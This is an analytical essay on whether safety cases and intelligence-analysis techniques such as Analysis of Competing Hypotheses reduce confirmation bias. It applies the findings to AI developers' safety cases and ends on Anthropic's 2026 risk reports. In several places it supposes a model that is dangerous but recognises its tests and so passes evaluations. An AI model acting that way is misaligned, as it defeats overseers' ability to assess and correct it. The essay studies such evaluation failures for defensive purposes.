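Nobody has good evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who have spent years developing them, describe the evidence for their value as poor. They consider a 2017 study by Rinehart and colleagues the main work on the question, but it relied entirely on published literature and on interviews in which people reported on their own practice. Habli and colleagues regard accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully as little more than detailed anecdotes.

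*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes how little anyone knew about the views of safety experts. Engineers' opinions are worth collecting, but someone who has spent four years on a safety case is not a neutral judge of whether it was worthwhile. Habli and colleagues similarly say that, in the very worst case, writing safety cases does nothing except give engineers the impression that the cases are valuable.

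Supporters and critics of mandatory safety cases can both cite the Nimrod accident, so it doesn't settle their disagreement. In *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the MIT Energy Initiative interprets the accident report as naming safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave, who wrote the report, thought a careful safety case would have prevented it. Both could be right if good safety cases help and bad ones create false confidence. To know whether the requirement is worthwhile overall, someone would have to find out how often each kind occurs and how the same engineers would otherwise have spent their time.

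The most direct experiment would give one group of reviewers a safety case for a system with several known hazards, give another group only the underlying test reports, and count the hazards each group caught. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Habli and colleagues list the obstacles to research on safety cases in general: few public examples, data that companies cannot share, little funding, a lot of labour, and managers who are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice to compare two methods. That last obstacle is much smaller for an experiment on reviewers, which needs only one finished system and two sets of documents.

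They also argue that simply comparing safety cases with nothing would teach little, because a safety case always has some effect, if only by taking money from other safety work. They want researchers to spell out how safety cases are supposed to help, compare this with rival explanations, including some quite negative ones, and see which best fits what happens on real projects.

The evidence for particular ways of writing or assessing a case is no better. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They listed an empirical assessment for only two, and found examples in which nine of the twelve gave implausible results. Reviewers can also check a case against the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues catalogued in 2006, but someone would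 still have to test whether using the catalogue improves their decisions.

### Counter-evidence in the UK defence standard

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires contractors to be able to find evidence against their own safety claims. The requirement is part of Defence Standard 00-56, which dates from 1991. The current version, Issue 8, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), describes counter-evidence as a sign that a product, service or system might not meet its safety requirements. Counter-evidence can come from incidents, accidents, engineering work or changes in the operating environment.

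The mandatory part of Issue 4, the 2007 edition of *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, never uses the word:

| | Issue 4 (June 2007) | Issue 8 (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| During development | The contractor provides compelling evidence that the system meets its safety requirements | The contractor also does engineering work "capable of detecting counter-evidence" |
| During use | The contractor analyses data that may refute the safety case, and acts if the data do refute it | The contractor reviews the safety case where operations differ from its predictions or assumptions |
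| In the safety case report | A summary of the case that highlights areas of risk | A summary from which readers can also reach any counter-evidence identified |

Issue 4 appeared nine months after the loss of XV230. Its mandatory clauses required contractors to look for supporting evidence while building a system and to deal with contrary evidence mainly once the system was in use. Its optional guidance went further and advised contractors to keep trying to refute the safety case. The Nimrod safety case predated Issue 4. Issue 2, from December 1996, was current when work on the safety case began, and Issue 3 replaced it three months before the work ended.

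Issue 8 also changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall", to avoid commercial ambiguity. A contract can still leave out clauses that conflict with other regulations or don't apply to the work.

The rule on engineering work in effect requires tests to be capable of detecting problems, but this is a weak requirement because a test that finds a problem only 10% of the time meets it. According to a note in the standard, the work should be rigorous enough to produce counter-evidence when a design falls short, but the note doesn't specify how much rigour is enough. The rule also doesn't require contractors to plant a known fault and check that their tests find it.

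The rule on reports would be a useful addition to AI safety cases. In the earlier example, a developer dropped a failed task suite on the grounds that it was badly designed. If that suite counted as counter-evidence, the report would have to give readers a way to find it. The developer could argue that a faulty test is not a sign of danger and so does not count. The rule would therefore have to cover every relevant test the developer ran, including those it later rejected.

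The standard's note on autonomous systems is more relevant to AI. These systems may behave unexpectedly because of how they work, so the contractor has to analyse unexpected behaviour and determine whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence. This is sensible, but it leaves the decision to the contractor, who is most likely to explain the behaviour away.

Nobody appears to have published a check of whether contractors follow these rules, and outsiders can rarely do their own because so few safety cases are public. The ministry can appoint an independent safety auditor but does not have to. Without one, a contractor that searched hard for counter-evidence and found none could submit much the same report as one that barely looked. An auditor can distinguish them by comparing the work they did with their safety management plans, where the standard requires them to state which methods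 they will use to show that requirements are met or to provide counter-evidence.

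## What did intelligence agencies do about one-sided analysis?

Like people who write safety cases, intelligence analysts must draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and they often expect a particular answer before they start. Since the early 2000s, American agencies have trained their analysts in structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures that make reasoning explicit and should make it less biased. In the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), analysts look for evidence against every explanation they consider. This makes ACH the closest precedent for a safety case that seeks disconfirming evidence.

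### The failures of 2001 and Iraq

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had several pieces of information about the plot but didn't put them together. For example, the CIA received a cable in March 2000 reporting that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put him on a watchlist until August 2001. Better reasoning by individual analysts would only partly have fixed this, because it was largely a failure to share information and follow it up.

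The failure over Iraq is closer to the problem with safety cases. In October 2002, the agencies' joint estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The research organisation RAND (2008) considers analysis central to both this failure and the one in 2001, and quotes the commission on Iraq's weapons, which found analysts "too wedded to their assumptions". Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors in the past, so analysts could explain a lack of evidence as successful concealment, and once they did, finding nothing could hardly lower their confidence.

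Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. Most of the reform concerned organisation. *Senate Report 108-359* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 2004) describes the aim of the committee's bill as turning a Cold War structure into an integrated enterprise. But *Intelligence Issues for Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2005) lists better analysis as a second goal of the reform efforts, alongside coordination. Under the U.S. Code, intelligence reports should now incorporate, "where appropriate, alternative analyses", which was the usual name for structured techniques when the Act passed. The law also requires a yearly survey of officers and employees about the objectivity of analysis. Congress added a training requirement on analytic standards in 2022 and amended it in December 2025.

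"Where appropriate" leaves a lot to the agencies, which filled in the details with handbooks. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2008) wrote *A Tradecraft Primer* partly to help its analysts meet the new standards. One of its examples of a badly framed question is "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", which assumes that the weapons exist. A companion handbook from the CIA, also called *A Tradecraft Primer*, presents its techniques as a way to deal with ambiguous information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind". The techniques then spread beyond the United States. NATO (2017) teaches a selection of them to staff officers with no training in analysis, and describes them as tried and tested.

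The Defense Intelligence Agency also told analysts that the more techniques they used, the more confidence they would have in their assessments. This is worrying because an analyst who uses five techniques and is still wrong may only have become harder to persuade.

### The eight steps of ACH

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, published ACH before either failure, so the method was available when the agencies wrote the Iraq estimate. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), Heuer writes that most analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop looking if it does. They overlook that most of this evidence would also fit other explanations. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

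ACH replaces this habit with eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of analysts who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
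4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or if an adversary had planted them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones you think are wrong.
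8. Name future observations that would suggest events are taking a different course.

Heuer considers the third step the most important. He illustrates it with invented evidence about a real question from 1993, whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein is worthless as evidence, because he might threaten retaliation or deny it whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are useful, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it were planning an attack.

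He had two reasons for scoring evidence against hypotheses in the fifth step. First, any amount of evidence can fit a hypothesis without proving it, since the same evidence may fit a rival, but a single item that contradicts the hypothesis may be enough to reject it. Second, people already give supporting evidence too much weight, and concentrating on contrary evidence should correct for this.

Heuer's best example is India's nuclear tests of 1998. American agencies had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer argues that ACH would have made analysts also consider the hypothesis that India was hiding preparations for a test. They would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see evidence of hidden preparations, which is again a question of detection power. But Heuer chose the example in hindsight, so it can't show that analysts using ACH in early 1998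 would have expected the tests.

### When counting gives the wrong answer

Suppose analysts want to know whether a country is about to test a nuclear weapon (hypothesis A) or not (hypothesis B). They have four items of evidence, with these invented probabilities:

| Evidence | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Inconsistent with | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government denies any plan to test | 76% | 95% | A | 1.25 for B |
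| Satellites see no unusual convoys | 72% | 90% | A | 1.25 for B |
| Senior scientists attend a conference abroad | 60% | 75% | A | 1.25 for B |
| Workers have sealed a shaft at the test site | 40% | 4% | B | 10 for A |

Hypothesis A has three inconsistencies and B has one, so counting inconsistencies favours B, but Bayes' rule favours A. If A and B start out equally likely and the items of evidence are independent, the odds in favour of A are 10 / (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25), or about 5.1 to 1. That makes the probability of a test about 84%.

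The count gives the wrong result because it weights a sealed shaft and a routine denial equally. Two items as weak as the denial would outnumber the shaft, but it would take eleven to outweigh it as evidence.

The same thing can happen to evidence that contradicts none of the hypotheses. If an observation has a 90% probability under one hypothesis and 30% under another, an analyst might reasonably mark it as consistent with both. The fourth step would then remove it from the matrix, even though it is three times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

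Starting probabilities can matter just as much. Dhami and colleagues (2019) point out that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. If the analysts had initially given a test only a 5% chance, the four items would raise it to 21%. B would then be more likely, and the count would be right, but only by luck.

### Other objections to ACH

Heuer justifies his scoring by appealing to the scientific method, in which researchers reject hypotheses and tentatively keep those they cannot refute. This idea is associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, and critics such as the defence scientist David Mandel argue that ACH misapplies it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, because the two cannot both be true. A sealed shaft doesn't refute hypothesis B, since workers might seal a shaft for some other reason. It only makes B less likely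 and, if A and B are the only hypotheses, makes A more likely by the same amount. There is then no logical reason to prefer counting evidence against hypotheses over evidence for them.

ACH also makes it easy to overlook connections between items, because analysts read the matrix one row at a time. A government hiding a test might issue a denial, move equipment at night and send its scientists abroad, all as part of one plan. If the three weak items always occur together, they provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability of a test rises from 84% to 89%, but the count is still three to one against a test. Safety cases have the same problem when several of their tests share a blind spot.

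ACH could also replace confirmation bias with its opposite. Analysts who look mainly for reasons to reject hypotheses may reject a true one because of a few weak inconsistencies. The method can also favour vague hypotheses over precise ones, since a precise prediction is easier to contradict. The hypothesis "India is preparing a test and hiding it" fits both a quiet test site and a busy one, so analysts will find few inconsistencies with it either way. For an AI developer, the equivalent is "the model is dangerous but recognises our tests", which fits every clean result. That hypothesis deserves serious attention, but being hard to contradict doesn't make it likely.

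The philosopher Tim van Gelder complains that ACH requires too many separate judgements, many of which contribute almost nothing to the answer. Even a modest matrix with four hypotheses and twelve items of evidence requires 48 judgements.

### What defenders can say

Heuer anticipated several of these objections. He calls the count of inconsistencies "only a rough ranking", because some evidence matters more. His example uses a double minus for a very strong inconsistency, and he suggests analysts could write a probability in each cell or add a scale for importance. In the sixth step, analysts check whether someone could have manipulated the key evidence, which might reveal that three items came from one deception plan. Heuer also acknowledges that intelligence analysis can't follow the scientific method completely, and insists that the analyst must make the decision rather than leave it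 to the matrix.

With these answers, ACH avoids the worst errors in the example. A careful analyst would give the sealed shaft a double minus, or decide that the denial was too weak to mark as inconsistent with anything. With probabilities in every cell, the analyst would have most of what Bayes' rule needs. But the count would then be redundant, and the analyst might as well multiply the likelihood ratios and include the starting probabilities.

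The freedom to overrule the matrix is harder to defend. Heuer says that analysts who disagree with the result must have left out something that influences their thinking, and should go back and add it. This makes sense if they did forget something, but an analyst who badly wants a particular answer could keep adding rows until the matrix supports it, and the resulting document would look more rigorous than an ordinary essay. A safety case author could do the same with a list of rival explanations.

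The better defence of ACH is that it is useful even if its scoring is crude. It makes analysts write down alternatives, and it leaves a record in which colleagues can find the exact cell of the matrix where they disagree. Heuer reports that people commonly become less sure of their first answer after using it. He also says that the method improves the odds of being right and calls it proven, but only a test can settle those claims about results.

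Intelligence agencies have already tried searching for disconfirming evidence, and Heuer designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for that purpose. Experiments testing whether ACH works have been mostly disappointing, which is relevant to anyone who proposes a similar remedy for AI safety cases.

### The key assumptions check

The key assumptions check is much simpler than ACH. An analyst or team writes down the current conclusion and lists every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. For each premise, they ask why it must be true, whether it holds under all conditions, and whether it is less true now than it once was. They then cut the list to the assumptions the conclusion depends on and note what information would undermine them. American guidance recommends spending an hour or two on this at the start of a project and checking the assumptions again before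 finalising the judgement. In the cyber safety case, the list would include the assumption that capture-the-flag scores predict success against real infrastructure.

People rarely notice the assumptions they are surest of. A team whose members all believed an aircraft was "safe anyway", as with the Nimrod, might never think to write that assumption down. Including someone from outside the team would probably help.

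### Devil's advocacy

In devil's advocacy, one person or group builds the best possible case against a conclusion that nearly everyone accepts. The advocate sets out the main judgement with its assumptions and evidence, then looks for faulty reasoning, evidence that colleagues ignored, and new evidence for the opposite view. *Devil's Advocacy*, an online summary of the technique, recommends it for questions that a group has worked on for a long time or must get right. It also recommends the technique to managers who want to reaffirm a group's confidence in its judgements. That is a poor reason to use an advocate, because a manager who wants reassurance has little incentive to choose a strong one.

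*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how the agencies tried to make devil's advocacy routine long before 2001. Two days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the agencies' joint warning report judged a major war unlikely. William Colby, the head of the CIA, concluded that analysis needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. His staff tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and in November 1974 finished a study of how to make the role permanent.

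The current and former managers the staff interviewed mostly opposed it. Many thought analysts should argue out their differences while drafting a report. Some said that an advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is an act. Others asked what policymakers should do with a contrary assessment that the agencies had no reason to think correct. These objections are reasonable, but the staff noticed that managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real impact. The same could easily happen at an AI company that lets the team writing a safety case decide how its critics will work.

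Colby's initiative ended without a decision. Marchio thinks its lessons contributed to later efforts, including the Red Cell, a group the head of the CIA set up after the 2001 attacks to challenge prevailing views.

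## Did the intelligence techniques work when they were tested?

When Congress called for alternative analyses in December 2004, only two small experiments had tested ACH, both with mixed results. Most later experiments have been more discouraging. ACH can make people better at judging how informative evidence is, but nobody has shown that it reliably makes their conclusions more accurate.

### The battleship experiment

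In 1999, Robert Folker found that ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the other early experiment. A journal republished the paper in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. The researchers recruited 24 employees of a large research company, 12 of whom had worked in intelligence analysis. The participants had to explain the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause nobody has conclusively established. A crewman might have rammed the gunpowder too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device.

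Everyone received the same 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. Half took an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read, while the others filled one in only at the end. The researchers measured bias by correlating participants' confidence in an explanation with how favourably they rated the next round of evidence for it. A correlation of zero would mean confidence made no difference to the ratings.

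| Participants | Correlation with ACH | Correlation without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| With analysis experience | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Without analysis experience | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The difference was statistically significant only among people without experience, and that result comes from seven people who used ACH and five who didn't. The calculation also counts each of them nine times, once per explanation in each of three rounds, so the result is less certain than it looks. ACH may have improved how novices weighed evidence, but there was no sign that it helped experienced analysts.

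Participants in both groups mostly gave evidence for their preferred explanation a little more weight than comparable evidence for a rival, and rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour. A reviewer would find the extra weight hard to catch, because each score looks defensible on its own. ACH didn't make participants significantly more willing to abandon their first choice. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy, because the true cause is unknown. It also couldn't measure how participants search for evidence, because they were given all of it.

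### The trial with 50 analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, used an invented case whose answer they could calculate. Fifty British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers told them each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They first gave a randomly chosen half of the analysts half a day of ACH training and told them to use the method. The others could work however they liked.

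If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule gives the Conda tribe a probability of 46%, the Dengo 31%, the Bango 15% and the Acanda 8%.

| Number of analysts who... | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each piece was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how much the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
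| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Training in ACH improved several of the analysts' habits but not their answers. Analysts with the training were right 36% of the time and those without it 33%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Ignoring the population shares probably caused large errors. The Conda make up 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%, a ratio of 6 to 1. Their final probabilities, 46% and 8%, have almost the same ratio. The 12 characteristics therefore fit both tribes about equally well, so an analyst who ignored the shares had almost no way to tell the tribes apart. ACH has no step in which analysts consider such base rates.

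A questionnaire at the end of the trial showed the same gap between judging evidence and combining it into a conclusion. Analysts rated how useful each characteristic was, and the ACH group's ratings correlated far better with the true values (0.68, compared with 0.17 for the others). But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate about the tribe.

The ACH group's probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% in the other group. The ACH group's individual probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that ACH does harm. It is better evidence against a large benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it.

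Step eight of ACH, naming future observations, didn't make analysts look for evidence against their conclusions either. Eighteen of the trained analysts named a total of 68 observations, of which 22 would support the analyst's conclusion, 19 would count against it, and 27 could do either.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts ranked the tribes by contrary evidence alone, as ACH requires, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. A defender of ACH could therefore object that the trial tested a badly applied version. But stricter compliance might not have helped, because 19 of the 25 counted evidence on both sides, which is closer to Bayes' rule than ACH is. An organisation adopting a technique also has to consider how its staff will use it after training. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after repeated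 instructions. They also point out that British defence intelligence's own manual departs from ACH by telling analysts to add up how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

### Vaguer evidence

The trial was unrealistic because real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence closer to real reports. In each of six cases, participants had to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They received a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with codes for their reliability.

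Before seeing the cases, participants stated what probability they attached to each phrase and code. The researchers could then calculate what each person should conclude from their own interpretation of the evidence. This tests whether people reason consistently, not whether they are right.

ACH users' conclusions matched their own interpretations no better than non-users' did. Both groups were far too cautious, giving answers that were on average 13 percentage points away from 50–50 when their interpretations implied 33. Some cases were mirror images, with the same evidence pointing the opposite way, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. ACH users missed that standard by 22 points and non-users by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance.

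ACH users also gave weight to evidence that they themselves interpreted as uninformative. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim should count equally for both hypotheses. Participants still favoured the hypothesis the informant had named, and gave such a claim about a third of the weight they gave a claim that was certain. People who didn't use ACH didn't fill in a matrix, so nobody can tell whether ACH caused this mistake or only revealed it.

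In a separate experiment that Karvetski and Mandel summarise, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Their probabilities also became less consistent after they applied the method.

### The search for evidence

*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2021) let participants choose some of their evidence, whereas the experiments described so far gave it to them. The study gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and a list of 24 questions, and each student could ask six. Some questions could further incriminate the suspect, and others could help clear them.

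Students who had learned ACH mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect, but so did students who had only read general information about biases. Both groups also rated the exonerating evidence as more important and gave similar estimates of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

ACH therefore made no difference to the search, the weighing or the conclusion, but the comparison was demanding because reading about bias may have helped the other students as much as ACH helped its users. Law students may also be unusually good at this kind of task. *Facilitating falsification in legal decision-making*, a thesis based on a survey, interviews and a case study, found that judges understand the need to look for evidence against a theory but struggle to do it in practice.

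In a newer experiment, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026), Otzipka and Volbert tested whether ACH reduces adversarial allegiance, the tendency of expert witnesses to favour the side that hired them. They asked 159 people who knew how to assess witnesses' credibility to act as experts in a child sexual abuse case. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an entry in an online library of thinking techniques, reports that allegiance affected which evidence the participants emphasised, and that ACH didn't significantly change the evidence they selected or how credible they found the witness.

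Product on Purpose also describes an earlier experiment by Otzipka, in which 222 law students assessed a homicide investigation. The students showed no confirmation bias to begin with, but using ACH made them significantly more confident in their judgements of guilt, even though the case was ambiguous.

### Was there any bias to correct?

ACH can't reduce a bias that people don't have, and another group besides the law students showed little of it. In 2024, Dhami, Belton and three co-authors published two studies that Product on Purpose cites as evidence against ACH. In one, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets chose between two hypotheses using ready-made matrices. The researchers designed the problems so that participants' choices would show how they used the evidence. Two thirds weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% only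 on contrary evidence.

ACH's rule is to count only contrary evidence. Of the nine people who did this, only a third changed their answers when the credibility of the evidence changed, the lowest share of any group, compared with 98% of those who weighed both sides. Nine people is a very small group, and they hadn't learned the rest of ACH, but the result fits the objection that the rule ignores useful information.

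In the other study, 161 staff and students at a British university received the same information in one of three layouts. Overall, 57% chose the hypothesis that someone relying only on supporting evidence would choose. A matrix with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns made this less common, but ACH's layout, with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, did not. The researchers suggest that reading across a row lets people consider one hypothesis at a time, which is easier.

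Neither study tested ACH as a whole, because the researchers came up with the hypotheses and judged which ones the evidence fitted, rather than leaving this to the participants. The studies are therefore evidence against the matrix layout and against the belief that most analysts consider only supporting evidence.

Other research did find confirmation bias among analysts. In a 1989 experiment that Cheikes and colleagues set out to replicate, pairs of army intelligence analysts predicted where an enemy would attack. They received equal amounts of evidence for the two most likely routes, yet tended to become more confident in whichever they had chosen first. They usually recognised when evidence contradicted their choice, but gave it less weight and sometimes dismissed it as deliberate deception. Whether analysts show the bias seems to depend a lot on the task.

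### How much the null results prove

Mandel, who worked on three of the experiments, co-wrote a 2024 review of six of them. It concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgements and may make it worse, although parts of the method might help. The review advises intelligence agencies not to make ACH or training in it mandatory.

Some of the individual results are weak evidence that the techniques don't work. Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment, which Karvetski and Mandel cite, tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the British government teaches its analysts, using a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to be swayed by the order in which evidence arrives. But the experiment had only a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect,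 so the chance of finding nothing was 55% if ACH had such an effect and about 95% if it had none. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, which would move someone from even odds to only a 63% probability that ACH has no effect.

The larger experiments are more convincing. An experiment with 227 participants in two equal groups has about a 96% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and the results of the trial with 50 analysts leave little room for a benefit. Brief training in ACH is therefore unlikely to help much with combining a fixed set of evidence. It is less certain that ACH makes judgements worse, because many of the differences behind that claim are small and not statistically significant.

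Longer training might work better. The British analysts had half a day of training, Karvetski and Mandel's participants saw a one-slide overview with further instructions in each case, and participants in the battleship experiment worked through a tutorial by email. None had months of practice with feedback, so the experiments don't show what that would do.

The tasks also left out what seems to be the most useful part of ACH, thinking of hypotheses that nobody has considered. The trial with 50 analysts listed the four tribes on the page, and 48 of the analysts identified all four. Heuer's best example, India's nuclear tests, depends on analysts thinking of a possibility they had overlooked. The little evidence on this point isn't encouraging. Dhami and colleagues describe experiments with 27 junior engineers in which ACH users didn't consistently come up with more hypotheses than people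 using two other techniques.

Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are more ambiguous than their task, so ACH should do even worse on them. This is plausible for combining evidence, which gets harder when the evidence is ambiguous. It is less plausible for thinking of alternatives, because their task did not test whether ACH helps with that.

### What did help

Simple arithmetic helped more than ACH did. In the trial with 50 analysts, the researchers corrected each analyst's probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gives four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, dividing each by 1.2 gives about 17%, 25%, 33% and 25%. This correction reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 13, and a more complicated correction reduced it to 15. Combining the more complicated correction with averaging across all 50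 analysts reduced the error to 9. Averaging just three analysts provided much of that benefit.

Part of this improvement doesn't depend on expertise. Correcting randomly generated answers also reduced their error, from 33 points to 21, because the correction removes impossible totals. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it didn't do for random answers. The analysts therefore knew something about the right answer that their individual mistakes had hidden.

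Using ACH first may even reduce the benefit of averaging people's judgements. Karvetski and Mandel report that in the experiment with correlated clues, averaged judgements were more accurate before people used ACH than afterwards, and that the gap grew with group size.

A looser version of the method has done better. In 2021, Stromer-Galley and colleagues tested a web application that lets people use elements of structured techniques without following fixed steps, and reported that its users reasoned better. The application has no matrix and lets supporting evidence count when people rank hypotheses, so its success doesn't show that ACH's scoring works. Improved written reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate conclusions.

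Some kinds of training also look promising. Mandel found in 2015 that only 53% of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had just rated as more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. Dhami and colleagues cite a video game that measures players' confirmation bias and gives them personal feedback. A single session reduced the bias for at least two months. In *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) reported that training reduced the bias in analysts who assess threats to a whole country, which is fairly close to assessing the risks of frontier AI.

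### From intelligence analysts to AI developers

Most participants in these experiments worked with a fixed set of facts, whereas AI developers choose and create much of their own evidence. The null results are therefore weak evidence about whether a deliberate search for problems would help a developer. A developer who doubts a clean result can build a new test, give the model a larger token budget, or plant a known flaw to see whether the auditors find it. Intelligence analysts can rarely rerun events. A technique that prompted developers to run better tests would improve the evidence itself, and none of the experiments could measure that improvement.

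But a matrix can only compare the evidence someone puts in it, so it would not reveal the failed task suite that the developer dropped in the earlier example. ACH showed no benefit in the only experiments covered here in which people selected evidence.

The commercial stake makes the unbiased control groups less reassuring. The Dutch analysts had nothing to gain from either hypothesis, but an evaluator at an AI company may know that one answer would delay a launch. A good technique would have more bias to correct there, so it could be more useful than in the experiments. It would also have to work on people who prefer one answer, and the experiment with expert witnesses suggests that ACH doesn't. That was a single online study of people playing a role, with no money or career at stake, so it may understate the problem.

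Experiments may also understate bias because they usually measure it at only one stage of an analysis. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a researcher who worked on a US intelligence programme about analysts' biases, argues that confirmation bias compounds over the stages of complex thinking and matters more where direct evidence is scarce. Both conditions fit safety cases well. If bias inflated the odds of safety by a factor of 1.5 at each of four stages (choosing hazards, running tests, interpreting results and reporting them), it would inflate them by a factor of about 5 overall. If the safety case then implied odds of 20 to 1, the true odds might be 4 to 1.

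The finding about confidence is more worrying for safety cases, which developers write to support one conclusion. A law student who becomes too sure of a suspect's guilt after using ACH misleads only themselves, but a safety case is meant to persuade a board or regulator, so its author's unearned confidence could spread to the people who decide.

The errors in combining evidence probably carry over to safety cases too. Most of the trained analysts ignored base rates that the researchers had given them. A developer has no reliable figure for how often models like its own turn out to be dangerous, and the notation of claims, arguments and evidence doesn't require one.

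ACH users also treated clues as independent, even when they were perfectly correlated. The overlap between two AI tests that share a blind spot is much harder to see.

Developers could easily try the arithmetic that helped analysts. Suppose an evaluator gives an 80% probability to the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The same evaluator is then asked separately how likely it is that the model is dangerous and passed mainly for a particular reason, and gives 20% for weak elicitation, 25% for recognising the tests, and 15% for training on similar tasks. The four probabilities add up to 140%, and rescaling them to total 100% reduces the original 80% to 57%. The rescaled number isn't necessarily right, but the evaluator would have to justify the original one.

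Averaging several people's estimates would help with their individual mistakes, but less with mistakes they share. If five employees all assume that the model can't recognise a test, their average will reflect that assumption. Dhami and colleagues describe a small experiment in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias was stronger in groups whose members held similar beliefs. A developer that wants to average estimates should therefore include people who doubt that the model is safe, and collect everyone's estimates before they discuss them.

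## Do published AI risk reports favour supporting evidence?

Anthropic's risk reports favour supporting evidence in places, although Anthropic also publishes a lot of evidence against itself. Its two reports from 2026 are the easiest to check, because METR reviewed parts of both and saw material that the public could not. In February, Anthropic rated one risk very low mainly because of a staff survey that leaned towards that answer. In August, its argument for safety relied heavily on not having observed severe misalignment. METR criticised the evidence both times but still agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk.

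### The survey of 16 staff

The survey concerned automated R&D. The fear is that AI models could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between nations or, if the models have dangerous goals, to cause a catastrophe themselves. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so its scores no longer showed what it couldn't do, and Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. According to METR, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

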